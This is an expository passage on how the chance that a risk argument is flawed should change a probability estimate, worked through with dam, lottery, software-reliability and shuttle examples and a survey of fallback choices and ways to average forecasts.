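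A lottery shows what goes wrong without such a rule. In *The Prediction Hierarchy*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, RobinZ (2010) describes a one-dollar ticket with one chance in 40 million of winning a million dollars. A friend argues that nobody can trust a calculation to one part in 40 million, so the buyer should be at most 99.99% sure of losing. That leaves one chance in 10,000 of winning, which is worth $100, so he should buy the ticket. The friend has implicitly set f to 1, which assumes that the ticket wins whenever the calculation is wrong. But lottery tickets hardly ever win, even if the calculation is wrong. With f at one in 10 million, the ticket is worth about two and a half cents, the same as before the correction.

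People often can't say what they believed before they saw an argument, or never had a belief about the subject. The earlier belief may also rest on the same source as the argument. If the woman always trusted the dam because engineers understand dams, a serious error by engineers should weaken that trust too.

### When the flaw is itself news

Going back to the earlier belief is right only if the flaw tells her nothing about X. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the condition exact. Write the probabilities as odds, so that one chance in 1,000 becomes 1 to 999. Then

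odds of X given a flawed reassurance = earlier odds of X × P(flawed reassurance | X) / P(flawed reassurance | no X)

The earlier belief stays the same if the last fraction equals 1, which means that a flawed reassurance is equally likely whether or not the catastrophe is coming. Faulty software that prints "one in a million" for every dam would meet this condition.

Competent engineers would not. Suppose there are a million dams, of which 1,000 will fail. The engineers notice the trouble in nine out of ten of the dams that will fail, and mistakenly issue reassuring reports on the rest. They also issue reassuring reports on all the dams that will hold, and 1% of those reports contain a serious error.

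| | Dams that will fail | Dams that will hold |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers notice trouble | 900 | 0 |
| Sound reassurance | 0 | 989,010 |
| Flawed reassurance | 100 | 9,990 |

Of the 10,090 dams with a flawed reassurance, 100 will fail, so f is about one in 100. That is ten times the earlier belief of one in 1,000. Bad dams are more common in this group because an engineer has to make a mistake to declare a bad dam safe, but can usually declare a good one safe without making any. The reassurance is still useful, since only 100 of the 999,100 reassured dams will fail, or about one in 10,000. Using the earlier belief as the fallback would give one in 100,000, which is ten times too low.

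The kind of error matters too. A reader of RobinZ's essay asked whether people should return to their earlier belief when they learn that a calculation was wrong. Toby Ord answered "Not quite" in a comment, because someone who is very confident in every part of a calculation except a small correction can keep some rough confidence in the result after learning that it contains an error. Another commenter pointed out that errors need not be equally likely to raise and lower an estimate. Someone will almost certainly notice a misplaced decimal point that gives a probability above 100%, but not one that makes a probability too small. The errors that survive checking therefore tend to understate the probability, so someone who learns of one should raise their estimate.

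### A rate from similar cases

The woman could look up how often dams like hers have failed. Suppose records show that ten of 10,000 older dams without detailed calculations failed within ten years. Then f is one in 1,000 and the mixed estimate is 11 in a million. Her neighbours can check this count, which is its advantage over a remembered belief.

They can also dispute which dams belong in it. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 were earth dams and the other 9,000 were concrete, and five of each kind failed. The failure rate is then one in 200 for earth dams and one in 1,800 for concrete dams. Her dam has a concrete core with earth piled against it. The mixed estimate is 51 in a million if she counts it as an earth dam and 6.5 in a million if she counts it as concrete. A commenter on RobinZ's essay calls this sort of dispute *reference class tennis*. *Multitudinous outside views*, which uses the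 price of Tesla shares six months ahead as its example, argues more generally that forecasters should start from the rate of similar events, but that they need some idea of similarity before they can pick the events, and there is no clear way to judge between such ideas.

For catastrophes that have never happened, the fallback estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of reference class. RobinZ compares the Large Hadron Collider with nuclear energy, another technology with only a small chance of devastating the planet. He concludes that someone who trusts the safety calculations at 99.9% or 99.99% should be at least 99.9999% or 99.99999% sure, respectively, that the collider is safe. Those figures imply a fallback estimate f of about one in 1,000. He could as easily have compared the collider with earlier colliders, none of which did any damage, or with first tests of new weapons. Ord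 remarked in the comments that his own paper's analysis of the collider had reached a very different result.

### The next-best model

Engineers can often fall back on a cruder calculation. RobinZ's example is a heat sink, the piece of metal that carries heat away from a computer chip. A detailed fluid simulation might give a precise prediction that the engineer trusts at 99%. A few lines of algebra give a vaguer one that he trusts at 99.99%, and his general knowledge of heat sinks gives a very vague one that he trusts almost completely. If the simulation fails, he uses the algebra, and if that fails too, he uses his general knowledge.

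In the formula, f becomes a mixture of its own. Let p₂ be the second model's estimate, e₂ the probability that the second model is flawed given that the first one is, and f₂ the fallback if both are:

f = (1 − e₂)p₂ + e₂f₂

Suppose a simple comparison of the dam's height with old flood levels gives a one in 10,000 chance of failure. The woman thinks that if the engineers' calculation is flawed, there is a 5% chance that this comparison is flawed too, in which case she would use the one in 1,000 from the records. Her fallback estimate is then f = 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.000145, about one in 6,900, and the mixed estimate is 2.4 in a million.

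Simple models make good fallbacks because they have fewer places for mistakes. But a simple model of a dam may leave out the same things as the detailed one. If both leave out the chance of a landslide into the reservoir, the simple model will be wrong in most of the cases where the detailed one is wrong.

*Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (Karnofsky, 2014), written at the charity evaluator GiveWell, goes further and suggests using all the models together, with more weight on the more robust ones. It applies this to the value of an action, such as a donation. Each model gives an estimate and a spread, which describes how far the estimate might move if someone improved the model. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, each model's weight is one divided by the square of its spread. Suppose a speculative model values a project at 100 with a spread of 50, and a more robust one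 values it at 10 with a spread of 5. The weights are 0.0004 and 0.04, and the combined value is about 11. The speculative model gets only about 1% of the total weight, whatever its estimate. Karnofsky is not at all sure that his scheme captures everything that matters, and the weights depend on judging each model's spread, which is no easier than judging e.

### The judgement of a panel

The woman could tell a dozen engineers who had no part in the calculation that it is flawed, ask each for the chance of failure, and average their answers. Suppose nine of them say one in 2,000 and the other three say one in 20. The average is about 1.3%, nearly all of it from the three higher estimates, and using it as f gives a mixed estimate of 130 in a million. The median is one in 2,000, which gives six in a million. If she thinks each of the twelve is equally likely to be right, the average is the correct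 choice, because it follows from the same law of total probability as the formula for m.

*Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) reports such a split among twelve experts who were asked how likely a safety system was to fail when called on. The experts heard a 20-minute presentation, requested more information, saw everything the others had been given, and discussed their judgements. Three of them doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it would fail less than once in 100 demands, but their beliefs implied an average failure probability of about one in 100, because a small chance of a very bad system raises the average a lot.

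A panel pools what its members know, but it can also count the same opinion several times. *In defence of epistemic modesty* distinguishes a person's probability "by my lights" from his probability after allowing for what other people think. The first might be 80% and the second 60%. A panel should collect the first. If nine of the twelve engineers have already moved towards a famous colleague's view, averaging the panel's answers can count his opinion up to ten times.

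### Even odds

Some people say fifty-fifty when they know nothing. For the dam, that means f = 0.5 and a mixed estimate of about 5,000 in a million, or one in 200. The rule needs no data and treats X and its absence as equally likely.

Giving each possibility an equal share makes the answer depend on how one lists the possibilities. If the list is "the dam fails" and "the dam holds", each gets a half. But a dam can fail because water runs over the top, because it seeps through the base, or because of an earthquake. Listing these three separately alongside "the dam holds" raises the chance of failure to 75%. People also usually know something about the event. Alexander uses 50% for his election, but he remarks in a footnote that incumbents usually do much better, winning around 90% of the time in Congress. With his billion-to-one model and a 1% chance that it is worthless, falling back on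 that record instead of 50% reduces the incumbent's chance of defeat from one in 200 to one in 1,000. Even odds are reasonable for a contest between two similar candidates, but hardly anyone would give a dam that has stood for forty years a 50% chance of failing.

### The worst case

The most cautious choice is f = 1, which treats the catastrophe as certain if the model is flawed and so puts m at its ceiling:

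m = (1 − e)p + e = p + e − ep

so the dam's mixed estimate is just over 1%, or 10,001 in a million. The advantage is that nobody has to argue about f.

Software reliability researchers at City University in London worked out this rule for safety cases. Bloomfield and colleagues stated it in 2007, and *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) developed it. One of their motives was the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor with a shutdown system that depends on software. The plan required that system to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, and the experts couldn't agree that the evidence was good enough. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that, since people were reasonably confident of one in 10,000, they could safely claim only one in 1,000 and treat that as the true figure.

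Bishop and colleagues asked when this is justified. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that software fails less than once in 1,000 demands and will say nothing else. The most pessimistic beliefs that fit his statement put a 99% chance on a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 and a 1% chance on software that always fails. The probability of failure on the next demand is then at most

0.001 + 0.01 − 0.001 × 0.01 = 1.099%

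The doubt is ten times as large as the claimed risk, so it makes up nearly all of the result. An expert who claims a risk of one in 10,000 would need 99.91% confidence in that claim to end up with one in 1,000. Bishop and colleagues call the bound too conservative to be useful on its own. More analysis can't remove the doubt entirely. In a talk on safety claims, Strigini (2025) stressed that even the best analyses by the best people can't give 100% confidence in a claimed accident probability.

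A record of use without failures does help. Bishop and colleagues calculated how the bound falls for an expert who starts out 99% confident that the failure rate is below 0.05%.

| Demands met without a failure | Worst-case probability of failure on the next |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05% |
| 1 | 0.30% |
| 10 | 0.085% |
| 50 | 0.057% |
| 1,000 | 0.050% |

A single success rules out software that always fails, so the worst remaining case is software that fails often enough to matter but rarely enough to have passed so far. The bound never drops below the expert's original 0.05%, however long the record of successes, unless he also gives some chance to the software having no faults. If he gives that a 50% chance, 1,000 successes lower the bound to about 0.02%.

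The record has to resemble real use, which is also a modelling assumption. If software meets 4,602 test demands without a failure, we can be 99% confident that its failure rate is below one in 1,000, but only if the tests are realistic and somebody notices every failure. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how a conservative bound can include doubt about another assumption, that test results are independent of one another.

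That test record also shows how far f = 1 can be from a reasonable belief. Software that has just met 4,602 realistic demands is not certain to fail on the next. Someone who started out thinking all failure rates equally likely would now put the probability of failure at about 0.02%, a fiftieth of the 1.099% bound. Even in the 1% of cases where the rate is above one in 1,000, it averages only about 0.12%. So the worst-case rule suits a regulator who wants to be sure not to understate a risk, but not someone who has to compare two risks, because it tends to rank them by how well people have argued about them. Risks over the next century also can't be tested repeatedly to lower the bound, as software can.

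For the woman below the dam, the six rules give these results:

| Fallback | f | Mixed estimate, in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Next-best model, then the records | 1 in 6,900 | 2.4 |
| Belief before the argument | 1 in 5,000 | 3 |
| Rate for older dams | 1 in 1,000 | 11 |
| Panel's average | 1 in 78 | 130 |
| Even odds | 1 in 2 | 5,001 |
| Worst case | 1 | 10,001 |

The highest candidate for f is more than 4,000 times the lowest. She can first throw out some of the candidates. If she still can't choose one, she can calculate the formula with a range of values for f.

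### Tests for a fallback

The fallback has to use the same definition of "flawed" as e, which is easy to get wrong when the rate comes from records. The 10,000 older dams had no detailed calculations, and their failure rate describes dams of that kind. If every one of them had instead come with a calculation as reassuring as hers, the ten failures would already include the effect of flawed calculations, and one in 1,000 would be a direct estimate of m. With e at 1%, f would have to be about one in 10 to produce that m. Using one in 1,000 for f would multiply by the chance of a flaw twice.

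A fallback estimate should not depend on the model that has failed. Suppose the woman's simple comparison of heights uses the same flood records as the engineers, and mistakes in those records account for half of the ways their calculation could be flawed. If the calculation is flawed, there is then a 50% chance that her comparison is worthless too, so f is 0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.001, or 0.055%. This is nearly four times the figure she had when she thought the comparison was almost independent. A panel's estimate can also depend on the failed model. Twelve engineers who have all read the report will tend to give answers close to its estimate, even after she tells them that it is wrong.

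The probabilities of rival claims also can't add up to more than 1. Take a lottery with a billion players and one prize, and use one in 1,000 for both e and f, as in the example of the one-in-a-billion report. Each player's chance of winning comes out at just over one in a million, which implies about a thousand winners among the billion players. Alexander explains why a possible mistake about the lottery shouldn't raise the chance that a particular player, Bob, wins. Someone may have rigged it, but there is no more reason to think they rigged it for Bob than for anyone else, so f for Bob is one in a billion, the same as the simple model's estimate. Ord and colleagues accept the general point, citing Yudkowsky's remark that lotteries would be impossible to run if people couldn't correctly predict probabilities below one in a million.

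Karnofsky objects to avoiding tiny probabilities whenever one feels unsure. He argues that this is hard to reconcile with the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events sum to no more than 1. He would hesitate to bet at a million to one that there is no flying spaghetti monster behind his head, because he could lose so much, but that doesn't mean he thinks the chance of a monster being there is one in a million.

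Claims that can be true together have no such limit, but we can still compare the number of events their estimates predict with the number that occur. If 50,000 dams each have a reassuring calculation and a mixed estimate of 11 in a million per decade, about one dam should fail every two decades. With even odds as the fallback, the mixed estimates would predict 250 failures in ten years. Records of dam failures would soon rule out one of these predictions, and a reader can run the same check on any f she plans to use widely.

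### Does a general doubt need a reason?

It is hardest to agree on how much reason one needs to doubt a model at all. *Advancing Certainty* (2010), by the blogger komponisto, argues that people who worry about overconfidence overcorrect for it. Yudkowsky had written that he couldn't make a million statements as firm as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. Komponisto finds this thought experiment misleading because a person making a million statements would get tired. He suggests imagining instead that one programs one's view of the world into a computer, feeds in the evidence from thousands of cases, and asks how many of the computer's verdicts are wrong.

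He allows that a calculated risk of 10⁻⁵⁰ may be too low, but someone who thinks so needs better reasons than those for believing the calculation. He considers "science has been wrong before" a weak reason. We know why Kelvin was wrong about the age of the Earth, and physicists now allow for radioactivity. Once they have fixed such a mistake, the old failures are no longer the right reference class for a new prediction, or at least count for less.

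That December, Alexander replied in the comments under his own essay that the right reference class for a modern physicist is past scientists who knew their predecessors' mistakes and planned not to repeat them. Kelvin may well have been one of them. Alexander proposed testing whether the best physicists of 1950 predicted the physics of 2000 better than those of 1850 predicted the physics of 1900. If the success rate over fifty years has not changed, today's physicists have no grounds for exempting themselves. The day before, he had taken a calibration test and got two out of ten questions wrong at 96% confidence.

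komponisto conceded that he found little in the essay to disagree with literally. What bothered him was that people treat a small number as arrogant in itself. He had once backed down from giving one chance in 1,000 that Amanda Knox, an American convicted of murder in Italy, was guilty, although he knew the case in detail. Answers like 10% or 30%, he thought, were for people who had read about it for a few minutes.

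Separating doubts about e from doubts about f resolves much of this dispute. Alexander's argument bears on e, since careful people's record of mistakes is a reason to keep e well above zero even when nobody can point to a mistake. But the record of physics contains no information about whether the Earth would be destroyed if some piece of physics were wrong, so komponisto is right to ask for a reason for f. Someone who sets f at one in 1,000 for a collider should be able to say why it isn't one in a million.

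### "Some other theory is true"

Giving such a reason is hard because "the model is flawed" covers every way the model might be wrong, including ways nobody has thought of, and so is not itself a model. Philosophers of science call such a hypothesis a catch-all. In 1900, an astronomer could work out how Mercury should move if Newton's theory were true, but not how it should move if some other theory were true, because the other theories included Einstein's general relativity, which nobody had yet written down, and countless wrong ones.

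The problem arises whenever someone uses Bayes' rule to weigh theories. Finding a theory's probability after an observation requires the probability of that observation under every alternative, and the catch-all doesn't provide one. Two named theories can still be compared, because the catch-all cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities. This doesn't help with f, because a decision about a dam needs the probability of failure itself, not a ratio between theories.

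It does help to name as many of the possible flaws as one can. Suppose the woman thinks that, if the engineers' calculation is flawed, the cause is as follows:

| Cause of the flaw | Probability, given a flaw | Chance that the dam then fails |
|---|---|---|
| Flood records too short | 40% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Foundations weaker than assumed | 30% | 1 in 200 |
| Slip in the arithmetic | 20% | 1 in 10,000 |
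| Something nobody has thought of | 10% | unknown |

The three named causes contribute 0.02%, 0.15% and 0.002% to f, about 0.17% in total. The last row adds between zero and 10%, so f lies between 0.17% and 10.2%, and the mixed estimate between 18 and about 1,020 in a million. If she uses the rate for older dams, one in 1,000, for the last row, f is 0.18%. Weak foundations matter most among the causes she can name, so she can ask someone to drill for samples. The catch-all is now a tenth of its former size, though in the worst case it would still outweigh everything else.

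Philosophers disagree about how to treat the remaining 10%. Some hold that a probability is a degree of belief, and that she can have one about the last row just as she can about a horse race. This lets her compare the dam with other risks and decide what to spend on it. Others hold that a number with no theory or record behind it only looks like information, so she should report the range. The range better reflects how little she knows, but one from 18 to 1,020 may not be enough for her to decide whether to move house.

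### Dropping a pencil

The method may seem to forbid everything, because no one can completely rule out a catastrophe. For example, the argument that dropping a pencil is harmless has some small chance of being flawed. If f, the chance that the drop destroys the world when the argument is flawed, is above zero, then multiplying the two chances by eight billion lives gives an expected number of deaths that seems to rule out dropping the pencil.

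Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of a way in which dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so it seems just as likely that *not* dropping it would do so. The expected losses then cancel. What matters for a decision is the difference in risk between acting and not acting. Write p₁ and f₁ for the estimates if one acts, and p₀ and f₀ if one doesn't. If the chance of a flaw is the same either way, the difference is

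m₁ − m₀ = (1 − e)(p₁ − p₀) + e(f₁ − f₀)

For the pencil, both p's are zero and the two f's are equal, so the difference is zero however large e is. Someone who assigns a 10⁻¹² chance that dropping the pencil kills everyone, an expected loss of 0.008 lives, has no reason to assign a different chance to holding on to it.

The dam is different because we know how it could flood the valley, and an empty reservoir couldn't do that. The woman should still subtract the chance that the river would flood the valley without a dam. Suppose that, if the engineers' calculations are flawed, the chance of a disastrous flood is 10 in 10,000 with the reservoir full and 4 in 10,000 with no dam. Then only the extra 6 in 10,000 counts against filling the reservoir.

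Exact cancellation is an assumption, and where the stakes are vast, a tiny imbalance would upset it. Karnofsky describes someone who hears that a donation will save the equivalent of 10⁵⁰ lives, doesn't feel sure enough to give the claim less than one chance in a million, and concludes that the donation saves 10⁴⁴ lives on average. He has gone from confusion to near certainty that one charity outweighs all others. Karnofsky would instead treat the one-in-a-million estimate as very weak evidence and rely mostly on what donations usually achieve. A commenter on RobinZ's essay similarly suggests that if a stranger promises an enormous reward in exchange for one's wallet, and one has no idea what is going on, the fallback is how offers from strangers generally turn out.

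Ord and colleagues' answer therefore holds when nothing distinguishes acting from not acting. Once someone describes a mechanism, however unlikely, f₁ and f₀ can differ, and the size of the difference has to be justified.

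## Combining the numbers and seeing which way the estimate moves

One line of algebra shows which way the correction moves an estimate. Subtracting p from both sides of m = (1 − e)p + ef gives

m − p = e(f − p)

The mixed estimate starts at p and moves a fraction e of the way to f. It rises if f is larger than p, falls if f is smaller, and stays at p if the two are equal, however large e is. The commuter is late on 2% of normal mornings and 50% of delayed ones, and one morning in ten is delayed, so his estimate moves a tenth of the way from 2% to 50%. That adds 4.8 points and brings it to 6.8%.

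Doubt about a model doesn't raise or lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe until someone says what they would believe without the model. If a decomposition gives X a probability of 5% and a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that it is flawed, their combined estimate is higher than 5% only if they would give X more than 5% when the decomposition is flawed.

| Fallback estimate f | Mixed estimate m | Change in percentage points |
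|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5% | −1.5 |
| 1% | 3.8% | −1.2 |
| 5% | 5% | 0 |
| 20% | 9.5% | +4.5 |
| 50% | 18.5% | +13.5 |
| 100% | 33.5% | +28.5 |

Two readers who agree on the 5% and the 30% can still reach final estimates of 3.8% and 18.5% if they disagree about f. Arguing about the decomposition won't resolve that difference.

The same fallback can raise one estimate and lower another. If a second decomposition gives 77%, and the reader again has 30% doubt and a fallback of 20%, then m = 0.7 × 77% + 0.3 × 20%, or about 60%. The 5% estimate rose to 9.5%, so the gap between the two estimates has narrowed from 72 points to about 50.

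### Why tiny estimates rise and near-certain ones fall

If p is one in a billion, only a fallback below one in a billion can lower the estimate, and few people are that sure of anything once they have set the main argument aside. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that extra uncertainty could just as well reduce a risk as increase it. They accept this for risks in general, but not for extremely low estimates, because almost any probability one might give X if the argument fails will be higher. An estimate of 99.9% almost always moves down, because nearly every fallback is lower.

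Alexander answers a version of the same objection. A bug in an election model that gives the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion might have hidden an even better chance, such as 999,999,999,999 in a trillion. It seems fair to let the two kinds of bug cancel out. They don't cancel, as a calculation shows. Suppose a flawed model that gives one in a billion is equally likely to be a thousand times too low and a thousand times too high. The true risk is then either one in a million or one in a trillion, and

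f = ½ × 10⁻⁶ + ½ × 10⁻¹² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷

The fallback estimate is 500 times the model's estimate of 1 in a billion, even though the model was assumed equally likely to be too high or too low. Correcting a large underestimate adds far more probability than correcting an overestimate can remove. With a 10% chance that the model is flawed, the mixed estimate is about 51 in a billion.

Doubt about the model doesn't always raise the estimate. A lottery player's chance of winning stays at one in a billion because the fallback is the same figure. Engineers who choose the most pessimistic value for every input may calculate a risk of one in a million for a machine that they think is ten times safer. If their calculation turns out to contain a mistake, their fallback could well be one in ten million, so doubt would lower the estimate, though it couldn't lower it by much.

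### Doubt raises small estimates further than it lowers them

Dividing the formula by p gives the factor by which the estimate changes:

m/p = 1 − e + e(f/p)

The last term can't be negative, so the factor never drops below 1 − e. A reader with 10% doubt can cut an estimate by at most a tenth. The smaller p is, the larger the factor can be.

| Model estimate | Lowest m if e is 10% | Highest m if e is 10% | Largest increase |
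|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 55% | 1.1 times |
| 5% | 4.5% | 14.5% | 2.9 times |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 10.1% | about 100 times |
| 1 in a million | 0.9 in a million | 10% | about 100,000 times |

To cut an estimate tenfold by doubt alone, a reader has to be at least 90% sure that the model is flawed, and 90% is enough only if X is impossible when the model is flawed. If f is a twentieth of p, the reader needs to be about 95% sure. If f is a tenth of p or more, no amount of doubt is enough. Raising an estimate tenfold can take much less doubt. If f is a thousand times p, a 0.9% probability that the model is flawed is enough.

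Someone who thinks a 5% estimate should be 0.5% therefore has to show either that a step in the argument deserves a lower probability or that the whole model is almost certainly worthless. Pointing out that models are often wrong isn't enough to justify a reduction that large.

The asymmetry is in ratios, since the estimate never moves by more than e in percentage points. Ord and colleagues point out that the correction matters mostly for risks that are both very unlikely and very serious. They compare a change from 10% to 10.001% with a change from 0.001% to 0.002%. Their 10.001% leaves out the small reduction in the first term of the formula. If e is 0.1% and f is 1%, the estimate of 0.001% roughly doubles, but the estimate of 10% falls slightly, to 9.991%. Both changes are small in absolute terms, so whether the correction is worth calculating depends on the stakes. An extra one-in-a-million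 chance of a billion deaths is an expected loss of a thousand lives, while the same extra chance of a house fire is hardly worth calculating.

Analysts often use pessimistic inputs to be safe, but Ord and colleagues warn that this isn't enough. Pessimistic inputs raise p but don't change ef. In the one-in-a-billion report example, where e and f are both one in a thousand, a tenfold safety margin on p raises the mixed estimate from 1.001 to 1.010 in a million. Refining the calculation to bring p down to one in a trillion would also make almost no difference. Once p is far below ef, only work on e or f can change the estimate much.

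### Limits when f is unknown

A reader who has no idea what f is can still use the formula. Since f lies between 0 and 1,

(1 − e)p ≤ m ≤ (1 − e)p + e

The gap between the limits is exactly e. For the decomposition with p at 5% and e at 30%, the mixed estimate lies between 3.5% and 33.5%. For the one-in-a-billion report, it lies between just under one in a billion and one in a thousand, a range too wide to be much use.

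Statisticians have used the same mixture since the 1960s to protect their estimates against bad data. They assume that most measurements follow the bell curve and that a small share, ε, comes from a source they know nothing about. One extreme value can shift the average a long way, so they look for estimates between the average and the median that stay reasonably accurate whatever the unknown source is.

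*Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors* (Berger and Berliner, 1986) applies the mixture to Bayesian priors, the probabilities someone holds before seeing the data. Because people can't state their priors exactly, Berger and Berliner replace the stated prior π₀ with the set of all mixtures (1 − ε)π₀ + εq. Here ε is the amount of error in π₀ that they consider possible, and q, the contamination, can be any distribution. With only two outcomes, X and no X, their ε is e, p is the probability π₀ gives X, and f is the probability q gives X. They also study narrower sets of contaminations, such as symmetric distributions with a single peak. Excluding implausible values of f also narrows the set of contaminations.

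Berger and Berliner ask how far the conclusions can vary once data come in. Suppose a warning sign appears that is four times as likely if X is coming as if it isn't. That multiplies the odds of X by four, so the range from 3.5% to 33.5% becomes 12.7% to 66.8%. Both limits rise, but the gap between them also widens, from 30 points to 54. Berger and Berliner also consider picking from the set the prior that makes the observed data most probable. This would be a bad way to choose f for a catastrophe that has never happened, because the data consist of years without X, and those are most probable if f is zero.

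Other researchers treat the range itself as the answer. Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, describe the lower limit as the least belief one gives an event and the upper limit as the most. They note that a single probability can't show whether someone thinks two outcomes are equally likely or knows nothing about either. In the decomposition example, the lower limits are 3.5% for X and 66.5% for no X, which add up to 70%. The remaining 30% is the flaw probability, which the reader hasn't assigned to either outcome.

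In the mixture, every event keeps at least a share 1 − ε of the probability the model gave it. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves the reverse, that any set of probabilities that leaves every event at least that share is a mixture of this kind. We can therefore work out how much doubt a person's final figure implies. Someone who accepts that a sound model gives 5%, but whose own probability is 1%, has kept a fifth of the model's figure, so they must put the flaw probability at 80% or more. Someone who raises a model's estimate from one in a billion to one in a million needs a flaw probability of only about one in a million.

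Statisticians who have plenty of data can set ε by how much they have. *An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions* (2021) uses the mixture for classifiers trained on few examples, and reduces ε as the number of examples grows. A model of an unprecedented catastrophe doesn't gain examples, so e falls only when people check the argument or find another argument.

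Sometimes a decision doesn't require a value for f, only a judgement about whether f is above or below some threshold. If L is the largest risk someone will accept, the formula gives

f ≤ (L − (1 − e)p)/e

If the woman below the dam (p one in a million, e 1%) would move house for any risk above one in 10,000, she should stay as long as f is below about one in 101. Her belief before the argument, the rate for older dams and the next-best model all give an f well below that, but the panel's average of one in 78 is slightly above it. So she doesn't need to compare the three low figures, and can concentrate on whether the three pessimistic engineers, who raised the panel's average so much, know something the others don't.

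### If the catastrophe happens

The formula also works backwards. The mixed estimate is the sum of the probability that X happens with a sound model and the probability that it happens with a flawed one. The share of the flawed cases in that sum is the probability that the model was flawed, given that X has happened:

P(flawed | X) = ef/m

For the one-in-a-billion report this is 1/1.001, or 99.9%. For the decomposition that gives 5%, with 30% doubt, it depends on the fallback:

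| Fallback estimate f | P(flawed) if X happens | P(flawed) if X does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 31% |
| 5% | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 63% | 27% |
| 50% | 81% | 18% |

A catastrophe counts against the model only if f is larger than p. When f is 1%, it is smaller than p, so a catastrophe lowers the chance that the model was flawed from 30% to 8%. The probabilities in the right-hand column change much less, because the absence of an unlikely event is weak evidence.

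One failure can change the probability that a risk estimate is flawed far more than a long run of successes, as NASA's official estimate of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 shuttle launches shows. Suppose that before the first launch, an outside engineer gave the estimate a 10% chance of being flawed and thought that, if it was, one launch in 50 would fail. (Both of the engineer's numbers are invented.) The shuttle flew 24 times without a disaster. At the higher failure rate, the probability of that was 0.98²⁴, or about 62%, so the successes would have lowered the engineer's 10% only to 6.4%. Then Challenger exploded on the twenty-fifth mission. A disaster on that mission was 2,000 times as likely if the estimate was flawed, so the 6.4% would have jumped to 99.3%.

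### Arithmetic and geometric averages

The formula takes a weighted arithmetic average of p and f. Probabilities that differ by a factor of a million make some people uneasy about this, since the larger one decides the result almost alone. They may prefer a geometric average, which multiplies two numbers and takes the square root. For one in a billion and one in a thousand, with equal weights, the results are far apart:

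arithmetic: ½ × 10⁻⁹ + ½ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1 in 2,000

geometric: √(10⁻⁹ × 10⁻³) = 1 in a million

Counting cases shows that the arithmetic average is right. Out of two billion cases, the billion with a sound model produce one catastrophe and the billion with a flawed model produce a million. The total is 1,000,001, or about one in 2,000 cases. The geometric average gives only 2,000 catastrophes, which is fewer than the flawed half produces by itself.

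With the weights from the original example, 99.9% for the sound case and 0.1% for the flawed one, a geometric average gives 1.01 in a billion, so the correction practically disappears. If a report calls X impossible, p is zero and so is the geometric average, even if the reader is 99% sure that the report is wrong.

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post from a wider debate about combining forecasts, gives the general reason. If one of several models is roughly right and nobody knows which, the arithmetic average of their probabilities is correct. The rival method, the geometric average of the odds, gives about 3.2% for estimates of 1% and 10%, where the arithmetic average gives 5.5%. The post also shows that the rival method can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. In its example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event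 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric method gives each event about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%.

The geometric method is useful in some cases, though. In the comments, one reader described a simulation in which experts watch the same stream of evidence and stop at random times. The experts who watch longest tend to give more extreme forecasts, so a method that gives extreme figures more weight does better. The same reader said the geometric method also beats plain averages on yes-or-no questions at the forecasting site Metaculus. In these cases, the experts all answer the same question with whatever they know, and a very low figure can reflect better information.

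In the formula, p is the estimated risk if the model is sound, and f is the estimated risk if it is flawed. The reader has already accounted for any reason to trust the model when choosing e. A geometric average would treat an extreme p as a further reason to trust the model, even though p only applies if the model is right.

A geometric average can still be a reasonable way to find f from several people's opinions. Of the twelve engineers asked about the dam, nine said one in 2,000 and three said one in 20. The geometric average of their odds gives a fallback of about 0.16%, which makes the mixed estimate 17 in a million, compared with 130 in a million using the arithmetic average. The geometric average makes more sense if the woman thinks each engineer has part of the evidence, and the arithmetic average if she thinks one of them is right and the others are simply wrong.

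### Doubts about the method and its inputs

The 90% doubt that Ord and colleagues allow about their own method is one case of a general rule. Let d be the probability that it is correct to take a report's estimate at face value. The estimate is then dp + (1 − d)m, and it can't fall below (1 − d)m. For the report with p at one in a billion and m at one in a million:

| Probability that face value is correct | Resulting estimate | Multiple of the report's figure |
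|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 million | 500 |
| 90% | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 99% | 1 in 90 million | 11 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 500 million | 2 |

Even a reader who is 99.9% sure that the correction is a mistake should still double the report's figure.

Ord and colleagues add that their method could go wrong only through a flaw in decision theory itself, which they say would be very big news. They are right about the formula, but its inputs can also be wrong. Doubt about f works the same way as doubt about the method, because m depends on the average of the values a reader considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. A critic might think that f for the one-in-a-billion report should be one in a trillion, but give a 10% chance that the original one in a thousand was right. His average is one in 10,000, nearly all of it from the value he thinks is probably wrong. His mixed estimate is about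 one in ten million, the same as for the reader with 90% doubt about the method. To stay near one in a billion, he would have to be about 99.9% sure that one in a thousand is too high.

When e and f are both uncertain and depend on each other, averaging them separately can give the wrong product. Suppose a reader thinks a report is equally likely to come from a careful team or a careless one. He would set e at 0.1% and f at 0.01% for a careful team, and e at 10% and f at 1% for a careless one. Averaging each input separately gives an e of 5.05%, an f of 0.505% and a product of 0.026%. The correct method is to calculate ef for each team and then average, which gives 0.05%, about twice as much. If the report contains a flaw, the odds are a hundred to one that the careless team wrote it, so the right fallback is 0.99%, close to the careless team's 1%.

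## Worked case: the safety of particle colliders

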